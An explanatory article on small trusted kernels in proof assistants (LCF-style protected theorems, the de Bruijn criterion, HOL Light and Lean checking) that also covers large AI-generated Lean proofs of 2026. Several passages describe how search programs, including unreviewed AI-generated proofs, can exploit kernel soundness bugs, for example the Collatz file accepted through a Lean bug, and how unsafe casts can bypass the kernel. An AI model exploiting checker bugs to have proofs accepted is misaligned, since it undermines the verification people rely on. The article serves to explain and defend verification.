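# Small trusted kernels and the de Bruijn criterion in theorem provers

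## What is a small-kernel theorem prover?

An interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Mathematicians use these programs to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that a processor, compiler or operating system does what its designers intended. In a small-kernel theorem prover, a statement counts as a theorem only if one short piece of code, the kernel, accepts its proof. The rest of the system can help find a proof but cannot certify it. HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean all work this way.

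The design helps with proofs that are too long for people to check by reading. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude and published it as Lean code, without a readable paper. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Written versions ran past 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. At a page a minute for eight hours a day, a reader would need almost a year and a half just to turn the pages.

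In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) declared full confidence in the proof one day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Nobody can have read the proof's 17 million lines in that time. The communities were confident because experts had already vetted the statement being proved, and several programs, including Lean's kernel, had checked the whole proof.

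Alpöge's proof is not an isolated case. In September 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with over 13.4 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, first tried to compile it on his own machine, which ran out of memory. Compiling it on a borrowed 96-core machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

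### Rules, proofs and search

A formal logic consists of a precise language for statements, a list of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and a list of inference rules. An inference rule lets you derive a new statement from statements of certain forms. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets you derive "q" from "p implies q" and "p". The rule depends only on the form of the statements, so a program can apply it without understanding what p and q mean. A formal proof is a series of such steps that starts from axioms, and a theorem is a statement that some formal proof reaches. The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn designed Automath, one of the first languages for writing formal proofs. *The design of Automath* gives the language's fundamental idea as "whatever is said correctly, is correct".

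A single proof step is easy to check, but writing a whole proof in steps that small is so laborious that hardly anyone does it. Instead, people write tactics, which are programs that search for all or part of a proof. Some tactics only simplify an algebraic expression, while others try thousands of combinations of known results. The kernel checks proofs written by an AI model the same way it checks proofs found by any other search program.

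The word "proof" therefore has two meanings, which *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) distinguishes. It can mean the formal derivation, step by step from the axioms, or the script, the text that a person or a model writes to produce that derivation. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are a script. The derivation behind it is longer. Rubinstein records that a second checker, nanoda, went through 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems) on which the main results depend, and each of those can contain many steps.

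Proof search programs keep growing, and nobody expects them to be free of bugs. The distribution of Edinburgh LCF, an early prover, was 900 KB in 1977, and Isabelle's was 133 MB by 2019, though Paulson and colleagues note that much of this is libraries of finished proofs. Users also add their own tactics. If a prover's soundness depended on all of these programs, a bug in any new addition could let it accept a false theorem.

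All the systems above let any code search for a proof, but only the kernel can accept one. A tactic has to turn whatever it finds into basic inferences, which the kernel checks. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk explain in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* that a tactic with a bug may fail or deliver a valid theorem other than the one the user wanted, but it will not deliver a false one. This guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, so the kernel is kept small enough for people to read.

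### Two kinds of mistake

A kernel is sound if everything it accepts follows from its logic. It is complete if it accepts every correct proof. (Logicians also call a logic complete when it can prove every true statement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of rules that covers ordinary arithmetic can do this.) In practice no kernel accepts every correct proof, since a correct proof can exhaust the available memory or time.

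Designers accept that a kernel may reject some valid proofs, because at worst a true theorem stays unproved for a while. The user sees an error message, splits the proof into smaller steps and tries again.

A kernel that wrongly accepts is a disaster. There is no error message, so nobody has a reason to look, and other people build on the result. Nor does the damage stop at one false theorem. Suppose the kernel has accepted both a statement P and its negation, "not P", and let Q be any statement at all:

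1. From P, infer "P or Q".
2. From "P or Q" and "not P", infer Q.

Both steps are valid in ordinary logic, and Q can be any statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or 1 = 2. Provers have a standard statement, False, that represents a contradiction. If a prover accepts a proof of False, every statement in the system becomes provable. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept something that does not follow from its logic.

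In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1.) Lean's kernel accepted the file because of a soundness bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check certain arguments in the definitions of some data types. Three days after the file was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. The same bug would also have allowed a proof of the Collatz conjecture.

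People who write proofs in good faith seldom stumble on such a gap. But a search program tries many candidates and keeps whatever passes, so it can find a proof that is wrongly accepted even if nobody intended it to. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which need protection only against mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them.

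A prover's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for its verdict to be right: the kernel, the compiler that translated it into machine code, the runtime system and the processor. Even processors can be faulty. Paulson (2025) recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* that Intel's Pentium chip was found in 1994 to make errors in floating-point division, and that the recall cost the company nearly half a billion dollars. Since October 2026, Lean's developers have shipped four additional kernels for rechecking proofs, but de Moura (2026) warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that even a kernel that has been proved correct could fail because of a bug in its compiler or runtime.

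Tactics and AI models stay outside the trusted computing base. A kernel can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but a person still has to read the statement, or specification, to check that it means what readers think it means.

### From Automath to Lean

Interactive proving is older than the kernel. Harrison and colleagues trace it to Paul Abrahams's Proofchecker of 1963 and to SAM V, which helped prove an open conjecture in lattice theory in 1966. The line of provers that leads to Rocq and Lean begins with Automath, which de Bruijn developed in Eindhoven in 1967 and 1968. He was inspired partly by a very involved proof that he had checked by hand, writing every step on a large sheet of paper.

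Automath has a good claim to being the first program to write a proof as an expression with a type, so that checking the types in a text also checked its proofs. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first theorem prover that actually worked, but SAM V seems to contradict this. An Automath text is a "book" in which each line must be correct given the lines before it. The largest, by L.S. van Benthem Jutting, translated all of Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen*, a textbook on the number system. The project effectively ended when de Bruijn retired in 1984.

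Robin Milner wrote a fully automatic prover in Swansea but "became shattered with the difficulty of doing anything interesting" that way. At Stanford, he and a few colleagues built a checker in which the user guided the proof. They finished it in 1972, and it is now known as Stanford LCF, after Dana Scott's Logic for Computable Functions, a formalism for reasoning about programs. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner wanted to remove two faults in the system. It kept every proof in memory, on a computer that dozens of people shared and that could address little more than a megabyte, and its set of proof commands was fixed.

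Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and started over with a new system, Edinburgh LCF. His group announced it in 1975 and documented it in a book in 1979. The system discarded proofs after performing them, and it came with a new programming language, ML, in which users could write their own tactics. This architecture is now called "LCF", although Stanford LCF did not have it. Mathematical progress was slow, and Paulson remembers that in 1985 the system's Cambridge successor still had no way to write 2+2=4.

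Mike Gordon, who had worked on Edinburgh LCF, adapted Cambridge LCF to a more general logic because he wanted to verify hardware. He launched the resulting prover, HOL, in 1986. John Harrison later wrote HOL Light, a prover in the same family. Lawrence Paulson began Isabelle in 1986 as a prover that could host many logics. Its most used form, Isabelle/HOL, dates from 1991 and is mainly Tobias Nipkow's work.

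Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand started Coq in France in 1984. Its type theory took its goals and some of its ideas from Automath. At first Coq was only a type checker. Version 4.10 added LCF-style tactics in 1989, and Coq has combined the Automath and LCF traditions ever since. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, uses essentially the same kind of type theory.

### Protected theorems and stored proofs

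The LCF architecture makes theorems a protected data type. A theorem is a value in the prover, like a number or a piece of text, but only the kernel's inference rules can create one. Other code may inspect theorems, pass them around and feed them to the rules, but the programming language prevents it from forging them. A theorem's existence is therefore evidence that a proof took place, and the system need not keep the proof. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, likens the kernel to that of an operating system, which alone may perform unsafe operations. He concedes that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, since it leaves no proof to check.

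The second idea is to keep the proof. A prover meets the de Bruijn criterion if it outputs complete proofs that a small, separately written program can check. Even when the stored proof, or proof term, is enormous, the checker can stay small because it only has to confirm that each step obeys the rules. Sceptics can write their own checker and then need to trust only that program and the logic. Supporters of the Riemann proof relied on this. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same raw proof file, and outsiders checked it with programs they had written in different programming languages. The drawback is that stored proofs take up a lot of memory, which is why Milner gave them up.

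The table gives the principle that each of the main systems follows, with examples of use that come mostly from Paulson.

| System | Principle | Used today for |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | Protected theorem values | Fast encryption routines at Amazon |
| Isabelle | Protected theorem values | The seL4 operating system; the layer that isolates customers from one another on Amazon's newest servers |
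| Rocq | Stored proofs | CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof |
| Lean | Stored proofs | Research mathematics, including the large AI-written proofs of 2026 |

Which principle is better is still disputed. Five days after the Collatz file appeared, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, called stored proofs dead weight. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a prover's own kernel had missed, and this time nanoda had accepted the file too. De Moura drew the opposite lesson, because the file had needed unrelated bugs in two separate programs and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it.

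## How does an abstract type of theorems keep faulty proof search from producing false theorems?

An LCF-style prover keeps no proofs, so its users rely on a programming language's type checker to ensure that every theorem had one.

In a typed programming language, every value has a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that uses one type where it needs another. Programmers can group code into a module and decide which parts the rest of the program may use. A type is abstract if its module exports the type's name but hides the way to build its values. Code outside the module can store these values and pass them to the module's functions, but it cannot build them itself. The kernel of an LCF-style prover is a module with an abstract type thm, short for theorem, and the functions that return a thm are the inference rules of the logic.

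### A toy kernel

Harrison (2001), in *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving*, presents a small example kernel for equational logic, in which every statement is an equation and proofs replace equals by equals. The module exports the functions below, which are slightly simplified here. The notation A ⊢ p means that p follows from the assumptions A, and the arrows show what each function takes and returns.

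```
type thm
axiom : formula -> thm               (* p ⊢ p, if p is an equation *)
refl  : term -> thm                  (* ⊢ t = t *)
sym   : thm -> thm                   (* from s = t, get t = s *)
trans : thm -> thm -> thm            (* from s = t and t = u, get s = u *)
cong  : string -> thm list -> thm    (* from s = t, get f(s) = f(t) *)
inst  : substitution -> thm -> thm   (* put terms in place of variables *)
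```

Inside the module, a theorem is just a pair: a list of assumptions and an equation. The function trans checks that its two equations share a middle term and then builds a new pair:

```
trans (A, s = t) (B, t' = u) =
    if t and t' are the same term then (A ∪ B, s = u)
    else fail
```

Code outside the module can pair an empty list with the equation 1 = 2, but that pair does not have type thm, so the compiler rejects any program that passes it to trans.

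It follows by induction that every thm is correct. The functions refl and axiom need no earlier theorems, and their results are correct because t = t always holds and p follows from p. Each of the other functions takes existing theorems and returns a correct one if those are correct. No other code can produce a thm, so every thm is correct however long its proof is and whatever program called the functions. Calling axiom on 1 = 2 does no harm, because the result is 1 = 2 ⊢ 1 = 2, which lists the false equation as an assumption.

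Arthan turned this argument into a formal requirement in *On Formal Specification of a Proof Tool* in 1991, when the British company ICL was preparing an industrial version of HOL. The requirement is that if every theorem in the system follows from the axioms before a step, every theorem must still follow from them after it. He deliberately asked for little more because ICL wanted to show that nobody could use the tool to prove False. A proof that the tool did everything users wanted would have been "both unnecessary and unfeasible".

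### The rules of HOL Light

HOL Light works in the same way but has a richer logic, which can also make statements about functions and sets. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, puts its kernel at about 400 lines of OCaml, a language of the ML family. pqnelson, in *HOL Light*, counts 396 lines of code in the September 2016 version, plus 148 lines of comments and 128 blank ones, for a total of 672. Debian's 2012 copy of the kernel, *fusion.ml*, has 671 lines, so the file's length hardly changed in those four years. Debian's whole HOL Light package grew from about 349,000 lines of ML in 2012 to about 637,000 in 2019, and the kernel's roughly 400 lines of code are less than a thousandth of the 2019 total.

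The kernel's terms are variables, constants, applications of a function to an argument, and abstractions. An abstraction λx. t is the function that takes x to t. The only logical symbol built in from the start is equality. Harrison, in *HOL Light*, lists ten primitive rules, in which Γ and Δ stand for sets of assumptions:

| Rule | Given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | a term t | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
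| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s(u) = t(v), if the types fit |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t and a variable x | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t), if x is not free in Γ |
| BETA | the term (λx. t) x | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | a proposition p | {p} ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p = q |
| INST | Γ ⊢ p and terms for some variables | the same theorem with those terms put in |
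| INST_TYPE | Γ ⊢ p and types for some type variables | the same theorem with those types put in |

HOL Light defines every other logical symbol from equality. "P holds for all x" means that P equals the function that returns "true" for every argument. False is defined as the statement that every proposition holds, so any other statement follows from it. The kernel could do without the rule TRANS, which Harrison included for efficiency, according to a comment in the source code. Hurd (2011, *necessity of the primitive inference rules*) believes that all the other rules are needed.

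Omitting a condition in the table can make a false statement provable. For example, ABS fails if x is free in an assumption, meaning that x stands for an arbitrary value there. Without that check, ABS would turn x = 0 ⊢ x = 0 into x = 0 ⊢ (λx. x) = (λx. 0), which equates the function that returns its argument with the function that always returns 0. Applying both functions to 1 gives x = 0 ⊢ 1 = 0. Substituting 0 for x turns the assumption into 0 = 0, which is provable, so 1 = 0 would be a theorem.

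Rules built on the primitive rule ABS are also subject to its check. *HOL Light Tutorial* (Harrison and Lee, 2025) shows an attempt to go from a theorem about x to one about all x while x is still free in an assumption. The rule used is not part of the kernel, but it fails with the error message "ABS" because it has to use ABS.

### Axioms and definitions

A kernel function called new_axiom turns any proposition into a theorem without assumptions. HOL Light starts with three axioms:

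- Extensionality: a function t is the same as λx. t(x).
- Choice: an operator ε picks an element with property P whenever there is one.
- Infinity: a basic type called ind has infinitely many elements.

A user could also call new_axiom on a false statement. The kernel keeps a list of all axioms, and anyone can print it with the command axioms(), as *An overview of HOL Light* explains. So the kernel guarantees that each theorem follows from the axioms on that list.

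HOL users rarely add axioms. They define new objects in terms of old ones, and the kernel checks that a definition cannot introduce a contradiction. To define a constant c, the user supplies an equation c = t. The name c has to be new, because defining the same constant as 2³² and again as 2⁶⁴ would make those two numbers equal, as Harrison and Lee point out. The term t may not contain free variables, because INST could then derive both c = 0 and c = 1 from a definition such as c = x.

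The last condition on constants concerns type variables, which stand for arbitrary types. HOL Light's kernel rejects a definition of c if t contains a type variable that does not occur in the type of c. Without this condition, c could abbreviate the statement that any two elements of type α are equal, even though its own type does not mention α. That statement is true of a type with one element and false of the natural numbers, so INST_TYPE could make c equal to both true and false. The designers of the original HOL system overlooked this condition. Gordon recalls that the system's definition rules had seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that they were unsound. The developers added the missing condition, and Andrew Pitts then wrote informal proofs that the repaired rules were safe.

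To define a new type in HOL Light, the user chooses a subset of an existing type and gives the kernel a theorem that the subset has at least one element, because the logic assumes that no type is empty. The kernel then creates a type whose elements correspond one to one to those of the subset, as Debian's *new_basic_type_definition.doc* (2019) describes. HOL Light constructs even the real numbers from objects already defined, without adding axioms.

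### Deriving symmetry

The toy kernel has a rule for turning an equation round, but HOL Light's kernel does not. Harrison and Lee show how to program it. The trick is to treat the equals sign as a function that takes its arguments one at a time, so that s = t is short for ((=) s) t. From ⊢ s = t, the derivation runs as follows:

1. ⊢ s = t (given)
2. ⊢ (=) = (=) (REFL)
3. ⊢ (=) s = (=) t (MK_COMB on lines 2 and 1)
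4. ⊢ s = s (REFL)
5. ⊢ (s = s) = (t = s) (MK_COMB on lines 3 and 4)
6. ⊢ t = s (EQ_MP on lines 5 and 4)

HOL Light packages these steps as a function called SYM, so users don't have to think about them. The code takes up a few lines of Debian's *equal.ml* (2017), outside the kernel.

Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes REFL t on line 4. Line 4 becomes ⊢ t = t, and line 5 becomes ⊢ (s = t) = (t = t). EQ_MP compares the left side of line 5, s = t, with line 4, finds that they differ and raises an error. If the programmer tries to fix this by giving EQ_MP line 1 instead of line 4, the rule succeeds and returns ⊢ t = t, which is true but useless. A faulty program can also run forever, but it cannot return ⊢ t = s when t = s does not follow, because every step passes through a function that checks its inputs.

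The same holds for much larger programs, such as Harrison's procedure for inequalities between real numbers, which is several dozen pages of code. The programmer can easily catch a true but unwanted theorem by comparing it with what was requested.

### Working backwards from a goal

Inference rules derive new theorems from old ones, but people usually work backwards, from the statement they want to prove to simpler statements that would imply it. In HOL Light, they do this with tactics, which are functions that take a goal and return a list of subgoals together with a justification function. Goals are ordinary data that any code may create, so splitting a goal into subgoals does not by itself prove the goal. The justification function produces the theorem for the goal by applying inference rules to theorems for all the subgoals.

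For the goal "p and q", for example, a tactic might return the subgoals p and q with a justification function that combines ⊢ p and ⊢ q into ⊢ p and q. Harrison's overview of HOL Light proves that m + n = n + m with just two tactics:

1. An induction tactic splits the goal in two. One subgoal is the case m = 0. The other is the case m + 1, with m + n = n + m as an assumption.
2. A rewriting tactic simplifies both subgoals with known facts about addition until nothing remains to prove.
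3. The prover then calls the justification functions in reverse order. Rewriting yields a theorem for each case, and induction joins the two into ⊢ m + n = n + m.

A value of type thm for the original goal exists only after the last step. Suppose a faulty tactic reduces "p and q" to p alone. The user proves p and seems to have finished, but the justification function receives only ⊢ p, so it fails or returns a theorem other than the one wanted. Paulson (2012) remarks in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* that such a tactic wastes your time but does not violate soundness. To save that time, HOL Light's interactive mode checks each tactic for this fault as the user applies it.

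### Searching outside the kernel

If every attempted step had to go through the kernel, automatic search would be very slow, since most attempts don't contribute to a proof. In his 2001 talk, Harrison advises separating search from inference. The search can use any data and shortcuts, and only the proof it finds goes through the kernel.

Suppose a linear arithmetic procedure has to prove x + y ≤ 3 from 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5. A search program looks for numbers by which to multiply the two assumptions so that their sum gives the goal. It may try many combinations before it finds that multiplying each by one third works. The formal proof needs only the successful combination. It adds the inequalities to get 3x + 3y ≤ 9, then divides by 3. If the search returns the wrong numbers, the resulting inequality is not the goal, and the procedure fails. The search program can also be a separate piece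 of software. Harrison and Lee connect HOL Light to the algebra system Maxima to get factorizations and antiderivatives, which are much harder to find than to check.

Users can write such procedures for a single job. While verifying square-root algorithms for Intel's Itanium processor, Harrison could prove that they worked for the vast majority of inputs, but he had to treat some difficult cases one by one. These cases were the whole-number solutions of equations such as 2²⁵m = k² − 7. He programmed HOL Light to list all the solutions by reasoning about odd and even numbers. In this example k must be odd, and writing it as 2k′ + 1 and dividing by 2 gives 2²⁴m = 2k′² + 2k′ − 3. The left side is even and the right side is odd, so the equation has no solutions. HOL Light returned the list as a theorem, so nobody had to trust the new procedure.

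### Time and memory

Running every step of a proof takes time, even without the search. Arthan estimated that commercial proofs take millions of primitive inferences. HOL Light normally stores no proofs, so it proves its basic library again each time it starts, which takes about two minutes. In the installation notes, the developers therefore recommend saving an image of the running program.

Some calculations remain awkward. Harrison's examples are arithmetic with very large numbers and certain methods of model checking, which explores all the states a system can reach. For such calculations, Isabelle offers oracles, outside programs whose answers it accepts as theorems without proof. Isabelle tracks which theorems depend on an oracle, and Paulson stresses that normal proofs never use one. Anyone who relies on an oracle has to trust it as much as the kernel.

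In return, the prover saves the memory that stored proofs would fill, which was Milner's reason for discarding them. Paulson wrote in 2012 that proofs still took up too much memory, even though he estimated that computers had 10,000 times as much of it as in 1975.

### What the guarantee assumes

Every value of type thm follows from the listed axioms, provided that the kernel implements its rules correctly and that OCaml keeps the type abstract. The axioms must also be consistent for the theorems to be free of contradiction.

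Inference rules are harder to write correctly than their length suggests. Paulson, in *Isabelle*, recalls that users of the early LCF systems found a serious bug every year or so. Most of these bugs involved clashes between bound variables, which are names used only inside an expression, like y in "there is a y different from x". That statement is true for every number x, but if a program simply replaces x by y, it becomes "there is a y different from y", which is false. HOL Light's kernel avoids the clash by renaming the bound variable first. If that step were missing, type checking would not catch the error, because the faulty rule would still return a thm. This is why researchers have proved versions of HOL Light's kernel correct.

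This protection also depends on the type system. OCaml includes an unsafe cast that treats a value as another type without checking it, and a program could use this to turn an arbitrary pair into a theorem. Older versions of OCaml also let programs change strings after creating them, including the names inside a finished theorem. The abstract type therefore protects well against honest mistakes in proof search, but a program written to deceive the prover may bypass the kernel.

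For users who want more assurance, an optional HOL Light extension by Steven Obua records every proof and writes it to a file, so a separate program can check it.

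## How does a stored proof let a separate program check the result?

Rocq and Lean store a complete proof of every theorem by default, so they satisfy the de Bruijn criterion. Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* defines this criterion as the "possibility of independent checking by a small program".

In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) gives a different version of the criterion, in which the checker must be small enough for a person to verify its code easily by hand. HOL Light's kernel might meet this version without storing any proofs. The wording he shares with Wiedijk is stricter because it also requires the prover to produce a proof that someone else's program can read.

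With a stored proof, the verdict no longer depends on the program that found the proof. Barendregt gives the example of engineers who verified the software of a driverless metro in Paris. They had to prove about 25,000 propositions and added derivation rules to make their prover more powerful. Without special care, 2% to 5% of the added rules were flawed and led to false statements. If the prover had to output a proof in basic steps, a checker would reject any proof that depended on a false step.

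A sceptic can write the checker decades after the proof. Wiedijk's *Automath* presents a new checker in C for de Bruijn's languages of the late 1960s, so the Automath texts of the 1970s can now be checked without the original software.

Checking a proof is also fundamentally easier than searching for one. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement of ordinary predicate logic, whether it has a proof. But a program can decide whether a supposed proof of a given statement is correct. Barendregt concludes from this that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. Suppose every theorem had a proof shorter than a limit you could calculate from the theorem's length. A program could then try every text up to that limit and so decide whether any given statement is provable, which Turing proved impossible.

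### Propositions as types

Lean and Rocq represent proofs as expressions in a typed programming language. The number 5 has the type ℕ of natural numbers, and a function that doubles a natural number has the type ℕ → ℕ. A proposition is also a type, and its elements are its proofs, so you prove a proposition by writing an expression of that type.

- A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Its type is A → B.
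- A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs.
- A proof of "P(x) for all x" is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x). The type of the result depends on the argument.
- False is a type without elements, and "not A" is the type A → False.

Modus ponens becomes function application. If f is a proof of A → B and a is a proof of A, then f a is a proof of B. A checker that can compute the types of functions and applications therefore already implements the logical rules for "implies" and "for all".

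### Checking a small proof

Take the proposition A → (B → A), which means that if A holds, it still holds when B does. Its proof is a function that takes a proof a of A and a proof b of B, ignores b and returns a:

```
fun (a : A) => fun (b : B) => a
```

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, gives the procedure for computing the type of such an expression. For each function, the checker confirms that the argument's stated type really is a type. It then puts a fresh variable, labelled with that type, in place of the argument and computes the type of the function's body:

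1. The outer function takes an argument of type A. A is a proposition and therefore a type, so the checker creates a variable a with the label A.
2. The body is another function, whose argument has type B. The checker creates a variable b with the label B.
3. The body of the inner function is just a, and its label gives the type A.
4. The inner function takes a B and returns an A, so its type is B → A.
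5. The outer function takes an A and returns a B → A, so its type is A → (B → A).

The computed type matches the proposition, and the checker accepts the proof.

Suppose a faulty tactic returns b instead of a. Step 3 then yields B, and the whole function gets the type A → (B → B). This proposition is true, but it isn't the one the tactic was supposed to prove. When the checker compares the two types piece by piece, it finds B where A should be and rejects the proof.

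Other faulty expressions have no type at all. If f is a proof of A → B and b is a proof of B, then f b has no type, because f takes a proof of A. For every application, the checker computes the argument's type and compares it with the function's input type. In f b, the two types differ, so the checker stops with an error.

### Adding a theorem to the library

A kernel receives proofs as part of declarations. The declaration of a theorem has a name, a type, which is the statement, and a value, which is the proof. Lean's kernel processes it as follows, and Rocq's works in much the same way:

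1. Check that the name is new, that the stated type really is a type, and that it contains no undeclared variables.
2. Compute the type of the value.
3. Decide whether the computed type and the stated type are equal.
4. If they are, add the declaration to the environment, the table of everything accepted so far.

Later proofs can use the theorem by name. The kernel then looks up its type in the environment and does not check its proof again. Axioms have a type but no value, so the kernel only does the preliminary checks in step 1 before adding them. It would accept False as an axiom, and users therefore have to find out which axioms a theorem depends on, as in HOL Light. (Declarations of data types need a longer series of checks.)

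### Equality by computation

Step 3 takes more than a comparison of symbols. Geuvers and Nederpelt give the example of three sets A, B and C. Suppose that u proves A ⊆ B and v proves B ⊆ C. The following expression then proves A ⊆ C, where z is a proof that x is in A:

```
λx. λz. v x (u x z)
```

The proof uses u as a function that takes x and z and returns a proof that x is in B. But the stated type of u is A ⊆ B, which does not look like a function type. The checker has to replace ⊆ with its definition, "for all x, if x is in A then x is in B", before it can type-check the expression.

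Two expressions are definitionally equal if the checker can show by computation that they are the same. It may replace names with their definitions, substitute arguments into functions and evaluate functions on data such as numbers. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. *ProofBridge* (2025) contrasts definitional equality with syntactic equality, where the expressions must be identical as written, and with propositional equality, the usual notion in mathematics, which may need a proof. In Lean, n + 0 and n are definitionally equal because n + 0 = n is part of the definition of addition. The equation 0 + n = n is also true, but Lean can't simplify 0 + n by computation while n is unknown, so the equation needs a proof by induction.

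Lean needs no such proof for 2 + 3 = 5. It has a basic proof called rfl, which proves t = t for any t. If a user offers rfl as a proof of 2 + 3 = 5, the kernel computes 2 + 3, gets 5 and accepts the proof.

In a large library these comparisons can be slow. Mathlib's definition of a field, a number system in which you can divide, has 19 components that the checker may have to compare. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes a tool that stores such structures in a form that needs less unfolding. A first version halved the compilation times of many files.

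### Redoing calculations instead of reading them

A stored proof can leave out a calculation if the checker is able to repeat it. This is the Poincaré principle, named after the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Barendregt illustrates it with a formula that joins twelve copies of a proposition p by "if and only if":

p ↔ (p ↔ (p ↔ … (p ↔ p)))

A direct proof from the axioms of logic would be long. A shorter proof defines B(1) as p and B(n + 1) as p ↔ B(n), so that the formula is B(12). A short induction proves that B(2n) is true for every n ≥ 1. B(2) is p ↔ p, which is true, and B(2n + 2) is p ↔ (p ↔ B(2n)), which is true whenever B(2n) is. Setting n = 6 proves B(2 × 6). The checker computes that 2 × 6 is 12, unfolds B(12) into the original formula and accepts the proof. The proof for a million copies of p would be hardly any longer.

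Mathematicians use the same method for proofs with many cases. A number is powerful if every prime in its factorization appears at least twice, as in 25 = 5² and 27 = 3³. The Erdős–Mollin–Walsh conjecture says that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) proves this in Lean up to the bound in its title. Such a triple must start with an odd number, since otherwise it would contain an even number that is not divisible by 4. Lean's kernel ran the calculations that narrowed the candidates to seven pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. In every pair, the number in between is not powerful. For the first pair, 25 and 27, that number is 26 = 2 × 13.

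All this computing makes the checker more complicated. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that the Poincaré principle puts some strain on the demand for a simple checker, but they find it justifiable because the basic steps of computation are simple. Chihani, Miller and Renaud, in *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, are more worried. They point out that such a checker has to implement a programming language. If a proof relies on a complex algorithm, developers can implement the algorithm outside the checker, which adds to the code users must trust, or write it inside the checker as a naive computation, which will probably take too long.

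As a compromise, Lean's kernel evaluates most functions by general rules but has built-in routines for adding, multiplying, dividing and comparing natural numbers. Users who rely on these routines also have to trust the software library that handles very large numbers.

Even so, the kernel can be too slow. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) gives a Lean proof about how many multiplications it takes to multiply two 3-by-3 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. The proof uses Lean's native_decide feature, which runs calculations as compiled code and accepts the results without a kernel check. This was 100 to 1,000 times faster than having the kernel evaluate them, but the computation still took about 478,000 processor-hours. Anyone who believes the proof also has to trust Lean's compiler and a C compiler. In a test with a toy program, a library compiled from an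 outdated definition led Lean to accept a proof of False. Mathlib does not allow native_decide. The paper also describes a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every check.

### The export file

To check a Lean proof with other software, you first have to export it from Lean. Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* describes the official exporter, lean4export, which writes the declarations in a chosen part of a library, and everything they depend on, to a file. The file contains names, expressions and declarations as numbered entries, and later entries refer to earlier ones by number.

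It also contains universe levels. Types have types themselves, and Lean arranges these in layers called sorts: Sort 0 is the type of all propositions, and Sort 1, also written Type, is the type of ordinary data types such as ℕ. In 2022 a user exported the declaration "constant f : Type" from Lean 3, the previous version. Brooks (2022), in *--only-export still gives a lot of exports*, shows the resulting file, in which four lines encode the declaration:

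```
6 #NS 0 f      name 6 is "f"
2 #US 0        level 2 is one more than level 0, so it is 1
13 #ES 2       expression 13 is the sort at level 2, so it is Sort 1
#AX 6 13       declare name 6 with type 13, without a value
```

The explanations on the right are not part of the file. The current exporter uses NDJSON, a common format with one data record per line.

A separate checker reads the file, rebuilds the declarations and checks each one as described above. You don't have to trust the exporter. If it garbles a proof, the checker should reject that proof. If it garbles a statement and the proof still proves the garbled version, the checker approves a different theorem, so *Type Checking in Lean 4* recommends that checkers print the approved statements for users to read.

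*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean, the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel, which is written in C++. By late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers on a common set of files, listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. They are written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, a typesetting language.

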